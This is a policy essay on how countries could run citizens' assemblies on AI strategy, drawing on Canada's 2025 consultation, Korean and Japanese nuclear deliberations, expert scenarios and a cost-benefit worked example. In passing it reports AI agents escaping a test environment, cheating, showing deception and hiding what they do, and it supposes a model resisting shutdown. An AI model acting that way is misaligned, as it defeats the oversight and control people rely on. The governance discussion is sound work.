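Canada heard from many more people but learned less about what the public as a whole thinks. For 30 days in October 2025, anyone could answer an online questionnaire about the country's next AI strategy. The industry ministry's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (ISED, 2026), reports more than 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers to 26 questions, or about six per respondent.

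The respondents were self-selected. Of those who named their sector, 35 per cent worked in technology. Only 5 per cent of those who gave their age were 65 or older, and fewer than 8 per cent of those who gave a location were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. More than 160 organisations and experts protested against the "national sprint" in an open letter. They wanted a more representative expert task force and a later deadline of 2 February 2026, according to BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The government kept its deadline, and in January critics launched a rival People's Consultation on AI.

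Officials used four AI models to sort the answers and the task force's 32 reports, and people then checked the results. Because the ministry published the reports in full, outsiders could compare them with the summary. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, found that the summary had softened the experts' advice. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and cover technologies Canada doesn't control. The summary instead presented trust as a goal everyone shared. Geist also used AI to summarise the reports, so his comparison isn't a perfect check either.

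Canada's government launched its strategy, AI for All, in June 2026, and a Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October. The council's twelve members and one ex officio member include Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance, along with investors, executives and a senator. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says the council will advise on the strategy, from sovereign infrastructure to safety. Ministers remain accountable for decisions.

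Civil society groups quickly objected to the council's membership. In an open letter, AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, they accept that the members are experts but say the council has no designated places for community organisations, trade unions, disabled people or young people. They want those groups added, and a separate process for Indigenous peoples, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments.

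Adding seats to Canada's council would bring in knowledge it lacks. But a trade union official speaks for members with a shared interest, and even thirty such representatives would not resemble the public. So far Canada has only appointed experts and consulted volunteers. It could keep its council for expert advice and convene a citizens' assembly to decide what the country is willing to risk.

### Two decisions about nuclear power

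South Korea has shown that a randomly chosen group can settle a national argument about a technical risk. Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30 per cent complete. His government halted construction and said it would accept the public's decision. A nine-member committee under a former Supreme Court judge ran the process, and groups for and against the reactors had been allowed to strike names from the list of candidates for it.

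The committee surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and chose 500 of them. The 500 received online lectures and a briefing book partly written by the two camps. In October, 471 of them completed a three-day meeting.

| View on the two reactors | First survey | Start of the final meeting | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 59.5% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 40.5% |
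| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | Not an option |

Both sides gained support as people made up their minds, but the supporters of construction gained more. The participants also voted on nuclear power in general, and 53.2 per cent wanted to reduce it. Moon accepted both results. Within days his government resumed construction and confirmed that it would build no reactors beyond those under way. The process took three months. Moon's successor reversed the nuclear phase-out in 2022.

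Japan had tried something similar after the Fukushima disaster. In the summer of 2012 the government offered three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15 per cent, or 20 to 25 per cent. It commissioned a deliberative poll, which measures people's opinions before and after they study a subject and discuss it. Of 6,849 people surveyed by telephone, 285 came to Tokyo for a weekend in August. Support for the zero option rose from 32.6 per cent in the telephone survey to 41.1 per cent on arrival and 46.7 per cent at the end. Much of the change therefore came before the participants met, when they had little more than the briefing material to go on.

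In September the government adopted the aim of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, though the cabinet avoided fully committing to the strategy. The government lost an election in December, and its successor dropped the aim.

Moon's promise made a difference. He had asked a question with two possible answers and agreed beforehand to accept either, even the one he had campaigned against. The Japanese poll, by contrast, was one source of advice alongside public hearings and some 89,000 written comments. In both countries a new government later changed course. A deliberation can give a policy a good start, but a newly elected government is still free to change it.

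### The mandate and the question

A deliberation on AI could follow this timetable:

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament sets the mandate and the question |
| 2–3 | Organisers send invitations, draw the panel and prepare the evidence |
| 4–6 | The panel meets for five weekends |
| 7 | The panel drafts its recommendations, votes and publishes them |
| 8–9 | The government replies and parliament debates the reply |

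The most common complaint about citizens' assemblies is that governments ignore them. Vague promises make this easy, and sweeping promises can too. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of the 149 outright and weakened many others. A government should make a more modest promise in writing, for example to accept, amend or reject each recommendation within eight weeks and give its reasons. Parliament could make this a legal duty. Mongolia went further in 2017 by requiring a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution.

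The mandate should also name an organiser with no stake in the result, such as an electoral commission or a retired judge. An AI ministry that wants more data centres is a poor choice, and so is a safety institute that wants a bigger budget. The organiser should work with a steering group in which each camp can veto a biased appointment, as in Korea.

The question should be one the government can act on. A question as broad as "What should be done about AI?" lets a panel spread its four days across any number of topics. The Swiss participants, who set their own agenda, made proposals on subjects as different as sports clubs and copyright. A yes-or-no question such as Korea's produces a clear answer but may leave out the best option. A good compromise is to set a few decisions in advance and let the panel add one of its own. Organisers should test the wording on a dozen people who know nothing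 about AI, and ask both camps whether it favours one of them.

### Choosing 120 people from 20 million

A larger country could reasonably start from the Swiss figures. A panel of 120 is three times the size of the Swiss one, so three times as many letters should be enough if people respond at the same rate. In Korea about 6 per cent of those chosen dropped out, so the organisers should draw 128 people to finish with about 120.

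| Stage | Switzerland | Country of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| Replies to the questionnaire | 734 | about 2,200 |
| Volunteers free for every session | 177 | about 530 |
| Places in the draw | 40 | 128 |

The letters would reach about one resident in 950. The panel doesn't need to grow with the population, because its accuracy depends mainly on its own size.

The draw then has to correct for who volunteers. Suppose a quarter of the country's adults have a degree. If the volunteers resemble the Swiss ones, about 261 of the 530 will be graduates and 269 will not. To match the population, the organisers need 32 graduates and 96 others. A graduate who volunteers has about a one in eight chance of a place, and a non-graduate more than one in three. Software can make this correction for age, sex, region and education at the same time. The organisers should also use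 the questionnaire to balance the panel by attitude to AI, because people who are enthusiastic or alarmed about AI may be keener to come than everyone else.

If 2 per cent of the population speaks a minority language, a panel of 120 people drawn at random, without quotas, has a 9 per cent chance of including none of its speakers. A quota would guarantee two or three, which is still too few to show how opinions vary within the group. The organisers could hold a separate meeting in that language and send its conclusions to the panel.

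Response rates may be much lower elsewhere. At half the Swiss rate, the organisers would need to send 42,000 letters. A country without a reliable address register could use phone numbers, as Korea and Taiwan did, and send recruiters to villages with poor coverage. The organisers need to pay participants for their time, travel and childcare, or the panel will lose the people who can't afford to give up a weekend without pay.

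### Evidence, opposed witnesses and secrets

Most participants will know little about AI when they start, but they can still decide, for example, how much delay in useful services to accept for a lower chance of a serious accident. A machine-learning engineer has no special authority on that question, and members of parliament already vote on vaccines and reactors without being specialists. Critics conclude that citizens can't judge such a technical subject. Forty strangers could not work out why an AI agent escaped its test environment, but they don't have to.

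The briefing pack should be short, with a common statement of facts and a chapter from each camp. Everyone on the panel must be able to use it. In rural Uganda in 2014, organisers of two deliberative polls on disasters showed the material on video because many participants could not read. For AI, a live demonstration of a model failing in the local language may teach participants more than a chapter on how developers train it.

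Opposing witnesses, like rival advisers, should appear together so that the panel can question both sides of a dispute, such as the one over the Hugging Face incident. Each camp should choose its own witnesses, and the panel should be able to call others. This would make it harder for the organisers to steer the panel, though they would still have some influence.

Most discussion should happen in groups of about ten, with a trained facilitator, since a few confident people tend to dominate a room of 120. The organisers should mix the groups each weekend so that no group settles into its own fixed views. The Swiss participants deliberately worked without AI. That seems wise at the drafting stage, when a chatbot could supply smooth wording that nobody had actively chosen. Translation software would still help a country with many languages.

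Some of the evidence will be secret. An intelligence agency can't tell 120 people which hospital is vulnerable to attack, and a developer won't hand over details that would help a criminal. A judge and two members of parliament from opposing parties could read the secret material and tell the panel publicly whether anything in it contradicts the briefing pack. The panel would have to trust them, as the public already trusts the committees that oversee intelligence agencies. Much of the evidence is already public, including the accounts that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute gave of their own agents' misconduct.

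### The vote, the reply and the review

The panel should write its own recommendations, vote on each by secret ballot and publish the vote counts. A random sample of 120 has a margin of error of about nine points, so a 66 to 54 vote is weak evidence of what the country would decide. If the panel adopts only measures that at least 90 members support, a majority of the population would very probably agree with them after the same preparation. The panel should still publish the measures that fell short, along with a statement from the minority. In Canada, Geist could expose the softened summary only because the full reports were public, and a panel's disagreements should be public too.

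The government then replies to each recommendation, naming a minister and a date for any it accepts. Parliament should debate the reply, and a few panel members should attend to say whether the minister has understood their recommendations. A minister may have good reasons to refuse a recommendation, such as a treaty or the budget, but has to give them in public.

A fixed date for reopening the question, perhaps six months after the vote, would limit the harm from an early mistake. The forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* compares an early assembly on AI to one on climate in the early 1970s. That assembly might have called air pollution urgent and climate change a problem for later, and people could then have cited its conclusion for years. The post also warns that AI safety may not come up in most assemblies unless somebody raises it, as the Swiss case suggests.

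### Where open debate is unsafe

All of this assumes that people can say what they think. DemocracyNext cites an estimate that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2022. In the United Arab Emirates, a participant who criticised the country's leading AI company could face prosecution.

Deliberation on narrow questions can sometimes work even under authoritarian rule. In 2005 officials in the Chinese township of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to rank thirty building projects, and largely followed their ranking. An Emirati panel could probably discuss how hospitals should use AI, but it is much less likely to be free to discuss surveillance or whether the rulers should have tied the country to American technology.

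Organisers can keep names secret and destroy the recordings, but this does little to protect participants when the state runs the assembly. If the government won't promise in law not to punish participants, it would be better not to hold the assembly. Universities abroad could interview residents confidentially instead. These interviews would be a poor substitute, but the government could not present them as public consent.

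### Keeping up with the models

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons grow about 5.7-fold in nine months, or 2.5 doublings.

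| Time that passes | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times |
| Nine months | 5.7 times |
| A year | 10 times |

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, a panel that started today would finish when models could manage about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A description of models' abilities that a witness gives in month four may therefore be out of date by the time a minister replies. The trend may change, and METR measures mostly software tasks, so these figures don't mean that AI will be nearly six times as dangerous.

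A short first round would reduce the problem. Japan held its poll five weeks after publishing the options, and Korea finished within three months. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that processing public input faster works against the slow reflection that makes deliberation valuable. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that slowing decisions a little may be useful because it leaves time to consider legitimacy and safety. Six weeks is probably enough for one well-defined decision, but not for a national position on AI.

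A standing panel could meet again within days of an incident, with members who already know the subject. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that random selection can keep up with technology because panels can reconvene quickly. It also says random selection protects against capture, but this is less convincing for a standing panel. Lobbyists would soon learn the members' names, and after two years the members might think more like officials than like their neighbours. Replacing a third of them every six months would help.

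The panel could also tie its recommendations to triggers. It might recommend that if two independent testers confirm that a model has acted outside its permitted limits, ministries must suspend its access to their systems until someone has investigated. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when models improve, and officials can apply it immediately. But somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and a country without its own testers would depend on foreign ones. The panel also can't write triggers for dangers it hasn't imagined.

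The three remedies work best together. A first round of about three months could set the country's priorities and write the triggers. About thirty of the participants could then stay on, with regular replacements, and check every three months whether the triggers still make sense. The cost would be modest. People's views about acceptable risk should change more slowly than the models do.

### What an assembly should leave to others

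Triggers also fit the most careful argument for limiting what assemblies do. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. An assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It should not diagnose a technical incident, which requires specialists, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. It also should not direct an emergency, though it can help set the limits within which officials may act.

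The Medicare breach shows why this makes sense. One assembly could have decided beforehand how quickly a developer must report a breach, and another could have judged afterwards whether the delays at OpenAI and in the government were acceptable, but no assembly could have found the flaw in the Australian portal.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants public deliberation to do much more. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for random selection in AI governance. In August 2026 she argued that there may no longer be time to begin with assemblies. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

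1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the text.

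Landemore thinks the first stage is feasible because Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. She accepts that a text based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, though, and she argues for starting now because time is short. The companies would also be running a consultation about how the world should govern them. Most people in low-income countries don't use the internet, so they would be missing from the first draft that everyone else then debates.

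A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang, gave a global assembly a more specific purpose. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay goes after the hare. Similarly, each developer or government might prefer a shared slowdown but race because it doesn't trust its rivals. To slow down together, they would need inspections and a witness they all believed. Evaluators engaged by the developers can't fill that role for a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both developers and states.

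The comparison with a stag hunt holds only if the racers would prefer to cooperate. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may want to race even when it can trust everyone else to hold back. Xiyue's division of tasks raises a second difficulty, because checking whether a laboratory has slowed down is technical work. A global assembly could choose the inspectors, question them and publish its opinion of their independence. This might matter a lot to a suspicious government, but the inspectors would still have to find the evidence.

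Tang is also the best-known advocate of broad listening, in which software sorts comments from thousands of people into themes that a government can use. In a conversation published by archive.tw (2025), Tang describes how Takahiro Anno, a Japanese engineer and novelist, campaigned on the idea and won a seat in Japan's upper house. Anno's new party got more than 2 per cent of the national vote. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green argue that people should be able to take part in governance every day, not just in periodic votes.

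This kind of listening can reach far more people than an assembly and pick up a local problem that no organiser in the capital had thought of, but its failures are harder to see. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might file those 200 under "community impact" or drop them. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sensibly argues that such tools should let readers trace a conclusion back to the original comments, let people challenge how the software has represented them, and preserve disagreement, which Canada's summary did not do.

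Broad listening and assemblies serve different purposes, and in Tang's view governments can use both. According to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI that three methods, including assemblies of randomly selected people, have to run at the same time. A country could collect public comments through broad listening for a month before its assembly meets, then give the assembly both the original comments and the themes drawn from them. Only the assembly should vote, because anyone can flood an open website.

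A government can commit itself to responding to a national assembly, whereas nobody has a duty to respond to a global one. A small state such as Peru might still reasonably prefer a global assembly, because its own citizens can't control how fast an American laboratory works. The Citizens' Track campaign would link the two levels. *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, published by the campaign's interim secretariat, the British organisation Connected by Data, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI.

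In July the campaign sent recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue, and in September it began designing a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. A country that wanted to bring its citizens' conclusions to the Dialogue in May would have to start inviting participants by January and would have time for only a short first round.

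## What a national deliberation would have to decide

The question "Is AI dangerous?" mixes facts, forecasts and values, so a panel of residents can't usefully answer it. Suppose a Ghanaian panel asks whether frontier AI is too dangerous to use in hospitals. How often today's models give bad advice in Twi is a measurable fact. Whether next year's models will do better is a forecast. How many mistakes to accept depends on what Ghanaians value.

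In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose that scientists estimate an AI system's likely benefits and risks, and that a political process, ideally involving citizens, decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can then compare the scientists' estimates with that level. The report came out of a workshop that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held in March 2025 with about thirty officials, researchers and people from industry.

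### Six questions in order

| Question | Kind of answer | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do now? | Fact | Independent testers |
| What may it do within the planning period? | Forecast | Forecasters who disagree |
| Where is the country exposed? | Mostly fact | Ministries, regulators, large companies |
| What does the country value most? | Value | The panel |
| What can the country influence? | Fact and forecast | Diplomats, lawyers, trade officials |
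| What will it do, and at which trigger? | Decision | The panel recommends and the government replies |

The order helps because people who start with the last question tend to choose facts that suit their answer. A minister who has already promised to sign a treaty, for example, will find alarming forecasts more convincing.

The planning period should be as long as the longest commitment the country is about to make. If the health ministry is negotiating a five-year contract for an AI system, the panel needs to plan through 2032, however uncertain the forecasts are.

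Values are easier to discuss as choices than as a list of principles, since almost everyone supports safety, jobs and independence. The organisers could ask whether people would wait six more months for a diagnostic tool if the delay halved its dangerous errors, or whether they would pay more for a weaker model that no foreign government could switch off. Some choices should require people to weigh AI against other problems. António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats" in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A small country has to pay for its response to all three from the same budget.

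To assess the country's influence, the panel should separate what the country controls, such as its hospitals and contracts, from what it can bargain over and what it can only ask for. Peru, for example, can order its hospitals to keep paper records. It can bargain with a supplier over notice periods, but it can only ask the United States to limit a training run.

### The evidence pack

The International AI Safety Report (2026) is a good starting point. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it makes no specific policy recommendations, which leaves the panel free to make its own. It covers what general-purpose AI can do and how that may change, what risks are emerging, and how well companies and governments manage them. The first two topics match the panel's opening questions. At 220 pages it is too long for most participants,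 so the organisers would need to summarise it in perhaps ten pages.

The report is also ten months old. When it came out, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that models were now showing early signs of deception and cheating (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The Hugging Face incident came five months later. The pack therefore also needs two briefs from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one on loss of control and one on how countries can build AI capacity. The brief on loss of control separates its findings about the incident from what might happen with more capable agents. According to the Panel, the brief doesn't treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

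Every number in the pack needs a date. The July *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. In November, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Participants who had only the July report could badly underestimate the pace.

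Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the two sets of documents aren't fully independent. The organisers should add serious critics of both.

The pack should put forecasts in a separate chapter that shows how widely they differ. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that many leaders of frontier companies expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, but other researchers are more sceptical. Segal adds that the companies hold much of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses. The best-informed forecasters therefore tend to have a financial interest in the subject, and the pack should list that interest beside their names.

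Cass-Beggs and da Mota offer five paths to 2030 that a panel could use:

- **Stall:** AI is barely better than today.
- **Plateau:** AI improves a lot, then slows in some important areas.
- **Fast:** AI keeps improving rapidly and is much more capable by 2030.
- **Accelerating:** AI helps to build better AI and matches people at most or all mental tasks.
- **Exponential:** AI far surpasses people at most or all of them.

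They consider a stall unlikely, but expect great change even if one happens, as businesses and governments put existing systems to use. They ask readers to consider the consequences of each path before arguing about which is most likely. This suits people new to the subject, because they can start the discussion without first choosing a forecast.

The briefing pack should still include forecasts of slow AI progress, but they need the same scrutiny as forecasts of fast progress. In the plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors and American investment stalls. Neither has happened. Progress could still slow in 2028, but anyone who predicts this now needs a newer argument.

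### The national exposure review

Foreign experts can't write the part of the pack about the country itself. An exposure review records where AI could do harm at home, including the harm from losing access to it:

| Area | What to find out | Who should know |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Which control systems use AI, and whether staff can run the grid without it | Grid operator |
| Banking | How many banks depend on the same model or cloud company | Central bank |
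| Health | Which services stop when a model does, and what patients already ask chatbots | Health ministry |
| Jobs | How much pay and export income comes from work that foreign clients could automate | Statistics office |
| Elections | How quickly officials can detect and answer a convincing fake | Electoral commission |
| Imported AI services | Which country's law applies, how much notice the supplier gives, and how long a replacement takes | Procurement office |

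Some of the exposure won't appear in any contract. The UN Panel notes that about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness. If the same is true in Kenya, many Kenyans are already getting medical advice from foreign AI, regardless of what the health ministry has bought.

The review should also look for places where the country uses too little AI. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a choice between dependency and weakness, because a state that limits its use of American and Chinese AI to stay independent may fall behind economically and militarily. For example, a power company with no AI in its control room is safe if a supplier cuts off access, but it may be slower to spot an attack by someone who uses AI.

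For each important service, the most useful figures are probably how many hours it can run without its AI model and how many days a replacement would take. If a hospital can manage without its model for eight hours but needs thirty days to switch to another, the panel can see the problem without knowing how the model works.

### Showing disagreement without averaging it

Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and five others put it at 30 per cent. The average is 15.5 per cent, which none of them believes. It also leaves out the most useful information, namely why they disagree and whether the disagreement affects what the country should do.

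The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, handled a similar problem by sorting expert opinion into three camps it calls the patient, the excited and the alarmed. The patient expect that technical limits and the difficulty of changing how firms work will slow AI down. On jobs, the excited expect large productivity gains to create plenty of new work for people, while the alarmed worry that AI will take over whole sets of tasks and that competition from AI-based firms will speed up layoffs. Carnegie then identified where exactly the camps disagree, which indicators to watch, and which policies make sense whichever camp is right.

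A Kenyan panel could do the same for the country's outsourcing industry, perhaps by tracking how many foreign clients renew their contracts and how many people each contract employs. If renewals hold steady while staff numbers fall, the people alarmed about AI are probably closer to the truth than those excited about it, and the panel would see this before the national unemployment figures changed.

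The organisers can present the dispute over the Hugging Face incident on a single page:

| | UN Panel | Tucker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do | Companies fail to oversee their systems |
| Preferred remedy | New safeguards for agents, added to reporting and outside scrutiny | Company liability |
| Evidence that would support this view | Agents keep cheating at companies with good security | Such incidents stop once companies follow ordinary security practice |

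The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. The Panel itself said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Their main disagreement is over whether better practices would be enough. A government could require incident reports and make companies liable without first settling this, because both measures are useful either way.

### Carnegie's four scenarios for middle powers

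Carnegie's October paper for middle powers applies the same idea to national strategy. Winter-Levy and two co-authors think the right choice depends mainly on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives.

Fast progress and a large premium produce the scenario called Chokepoint World, in which one or a few companies build systems that rivals can't easily copy. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap with China widens, and American security agencies restrict who can use the best models. The names of the other three scenarios, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage, fit the remaining combinations most naturally as shown below. The table applies three policies to each scenario. Its entries are judgements, which a panel is free to dispute.

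| Scenario | Joining a call for limits | Access deal | Domestic resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World (fast, large premium) | Badly needed but hard to win | Very valuable, and easy for Washington to break | Reduces local damage, but may fail against the newest attacks |
| Transform or Die (fast, small premium) | Has to cover many developers, including those whose models anyone can download | Worth little | Very valuable, because attackers have strong models too |
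| Tiered Access (slow, large premium) | Best chance of success, with few developers and time to negotiate | Valuable, with time to get good terms | Useful if a supplier cuts the country off |
| Adopt for Advantage (slow, small premium) | Cheap but less urgent | Poor value, and may lock the country in | Useful, and can grow gradually |

An access deal depends most on the scenario. If a free model is nearly as good as the best American one, Canada gains little by promising land, power or diplomatic support for early access. If the gap is large, the same deal could determine whether Canadian banks can defend themselves. But a large gap also makes Washington less dependent on its partners' goodwill, which makes the deal less secure.

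A country would lose little by joining a call for limits in any scenario, unless the United States retaliated. The call would probably have the best chance of succeeding under Tiered Access, because governments would have only a few companies to regulate and could agree on rules before those rules went out of date. In Transform or Die, a treaty that covered three American companies would not address most of the problem.

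Domestic resilience is worth having in all four. It means working backups, staff who can run a service by hand, more than one supplier and decent cybersecurity. These measures help against a criminal, a runaway AI agent or American export restrictions, so a government can start on them before it knows which to expect. Winter-Levy and two co-authors put more emphasis on leverage at a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. This may be the better investment for Japan, but Kenya has no such chokepoint to develop.

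The result depends partly on which variables are chosen. Neither of Carnegie's two variables is about whether people can control the AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do include controllability, and one of their scenarios is an uncontrollable superintelligence that threatens human existence. Keeping paper records in hospitals would not help in that scenario, and the only response Cass-Beggs and da Mota list for it is international cooperation to prevent anyone from developing such a system. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, chooses two economic variables: whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to compete. In one resulting scenario, "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them. A country could then switch suppliers easily, so a long exclusive deal would be a mistake even though AI would still be expensive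 to build.

A panel should test its preferred policy against at least one scenario designed by someone who disagrees with that policy. On the evidence so far, resilience is the safest first choice, but it can't replace limits on AI for anyone who takes the risk of losing control of it seriously.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula can help a panel to compare policies. A measure is worth its cost when

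p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance of the harm over the planning period, r is the share of that chance that the measure removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and c is the cost of the measure.

This example uses made-up figures for an invented country of 20 million people. A cyberattack or model failure that shut down its hospitals' computers for weeks would cost $2 billion. Offline backups and regular drills would cost $40 million over five years and remove 40 per cent of the risk. If p, the probability of such a shutdown, is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.40 × $2 billion, or $80 million, which is twice the cost.

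A severe loss of control over AI anywhere in the world would cost the same country $500 billion. Campaigning for limits would cost it $5 million for diplomats and experts. If the country acted alone, it might remove a hundred-thousandth of the risk.

| Measure | r | Cost | Benefit if p is 1% | Benefit if p is 10% | Benefit if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital backups | 40% | $40m | $8m | $80m | $240m |
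| Campaigning alone for limits | 0.001% | $5m | $0.05m | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| A coalition that works | 0.2% | $5m | $10m | $100m | $300m |
| Joining, with a one in ten chance of being the member that makes it work | 0.02% | $5m | $1m | $10m | $30m |

The hospital backups are worth their cost if p is above 5 per cent. An expert who puts p at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 30 would both buy them, so they do not need to settle their disagreement. Only someone who puts p below 5 per cent has a reason to object, so the panel can concentrate on that person's evidence.

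The value of r is large for hospitals because the government controls them and can order a backup, inspect it and punish a manager who skips the drills. The same goes for a power grid that engineers can run by hand. A small state has no such control over a developer in California, so its r for global risk is tiny. In the example, even if the catastrophe were certain, the country would only break even by campaigning alone.

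A coalition changes r because a developer or a superpower can ignore one small market more easily than twenty, particularly if some of the twenty make chips or chip-making machines. Chatham House's study of earlier cyber crises also concludes that middle powers are stronger together. But the third row of the table overstates the case for each member to join, since a country should count only what its own membership adds. If the coalition would succeed anyway, joining adds nothing to r, and the country is tempted to leave the burden to others. If the coalition needs one more member to succeed, joining adds the full 0.2 per cent. In the last row, the country has a one in ten chance of being that member, and joining is worthwhile at 10 and 30 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

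Retaliation could change the answer again. If Washington responded by blocking $200 million of chips, the cost would rise to $205 million. Even a member whose participation was certain to be decisive would then gain only if p were above 20.5 per cent. An agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined reduces this danger, because no country bears the cost of a coalition that fails.

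### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, because the expected loss in both cases is $100 million. But a country can recover from losing $1 billion and learn from the mistake, while it may never recover from the larger loss. Nor can any sum of money sensibly represent the loss of its ability to govern itself. A panel could therefore set a maximum chance of irreversible harm that it will accept, whatever the expected gain. It could also favour measures that keep options open, such as a contract the country can leave after a year.

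Measuring every loss in dollars also leaves out fairness. An hour without card payments in the capital may cost more than a month without a rural clinic, because people in the capital spend more. A government that followed the formula strictly would protect the banks first. The panel might instead count the people affected, or insist that every region keep a minimum level of health care before anyone pays for extra protection elsewhere.

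The example also counts only losses at home. If nineteen other countries would each lose as much as the invented country, and it cared about them equally, campaigning alone would be worth twenty times as much to it. At a 10 per cent risk, the benefit would rise from $0.5 million to $10 million, twice the cost. Few governments would weigh foreign losses equally with their own, but most accept some duty not to harm their neighbours. A state that hosts a data centre should care if an AI agent uses it to attack a hospital across the border, even if the attack causes no losses at home.

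### A model set of positions

The final document should be short enough for a minister to use during an incident. The version below is for the invented country, which imports all its frontier models and earns export income from back-office work. It assumes the government adopts the positions in July 2027. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real panel would set its own.

| Subject | Position | Trigger and response | Responsible body | First review |
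|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | No public body uses an AI system that its staff can't shut down. The country supports a worldwide ban on AI that builds its successors without human control. | Two independent testers confirm that a model has resisted shutdown outside a test: ministries stop using it within a day, and the country asks for an urgent UN meeting. | Prime minister's office | September 2027 |
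| Model access | The country accepts access deals only if they include 90 days' notice of suspension and leave it free to vote as it likes on AI safety. | A supplier suspends access, or one supplier comes to serve more than half of critical services: the ministry activates backups or moves some services to a competitor. | Digital ministry | January 2028 |
| Incident response | Developers and public bodies report serious incidents within 24 hours. | An AI agent enters a government, hospital or grid system without permission: the duty officer can disconnect the system at once and must tell a minister within two hours. | National cybersecurity team | October 2027 |
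| Procurement | Critical services buy AI only with tests in local languages and a backup that works. | A service fails its yearly drill without AI: it can't expand its use of AI until it passes. | Procurement office, checked by the national auditor | January 2028 |
| International votes | The country votes for incident reporting, independent testing and help for poorer states. It opposes permanent limits that only a few states control. | A coalition reaches 20 per cent of world output, or a major chip-making state joins: the government asks parliament to approve binding membership. | Foreign ministry | December 2027 |
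| Displaced workers | People who lose work to AI get income support and paid retraining. | Payroll jobs in call centres and back offices fall by 10 per cent within a year: six months of support starts automatically. | Labour ministry | October 2027 |

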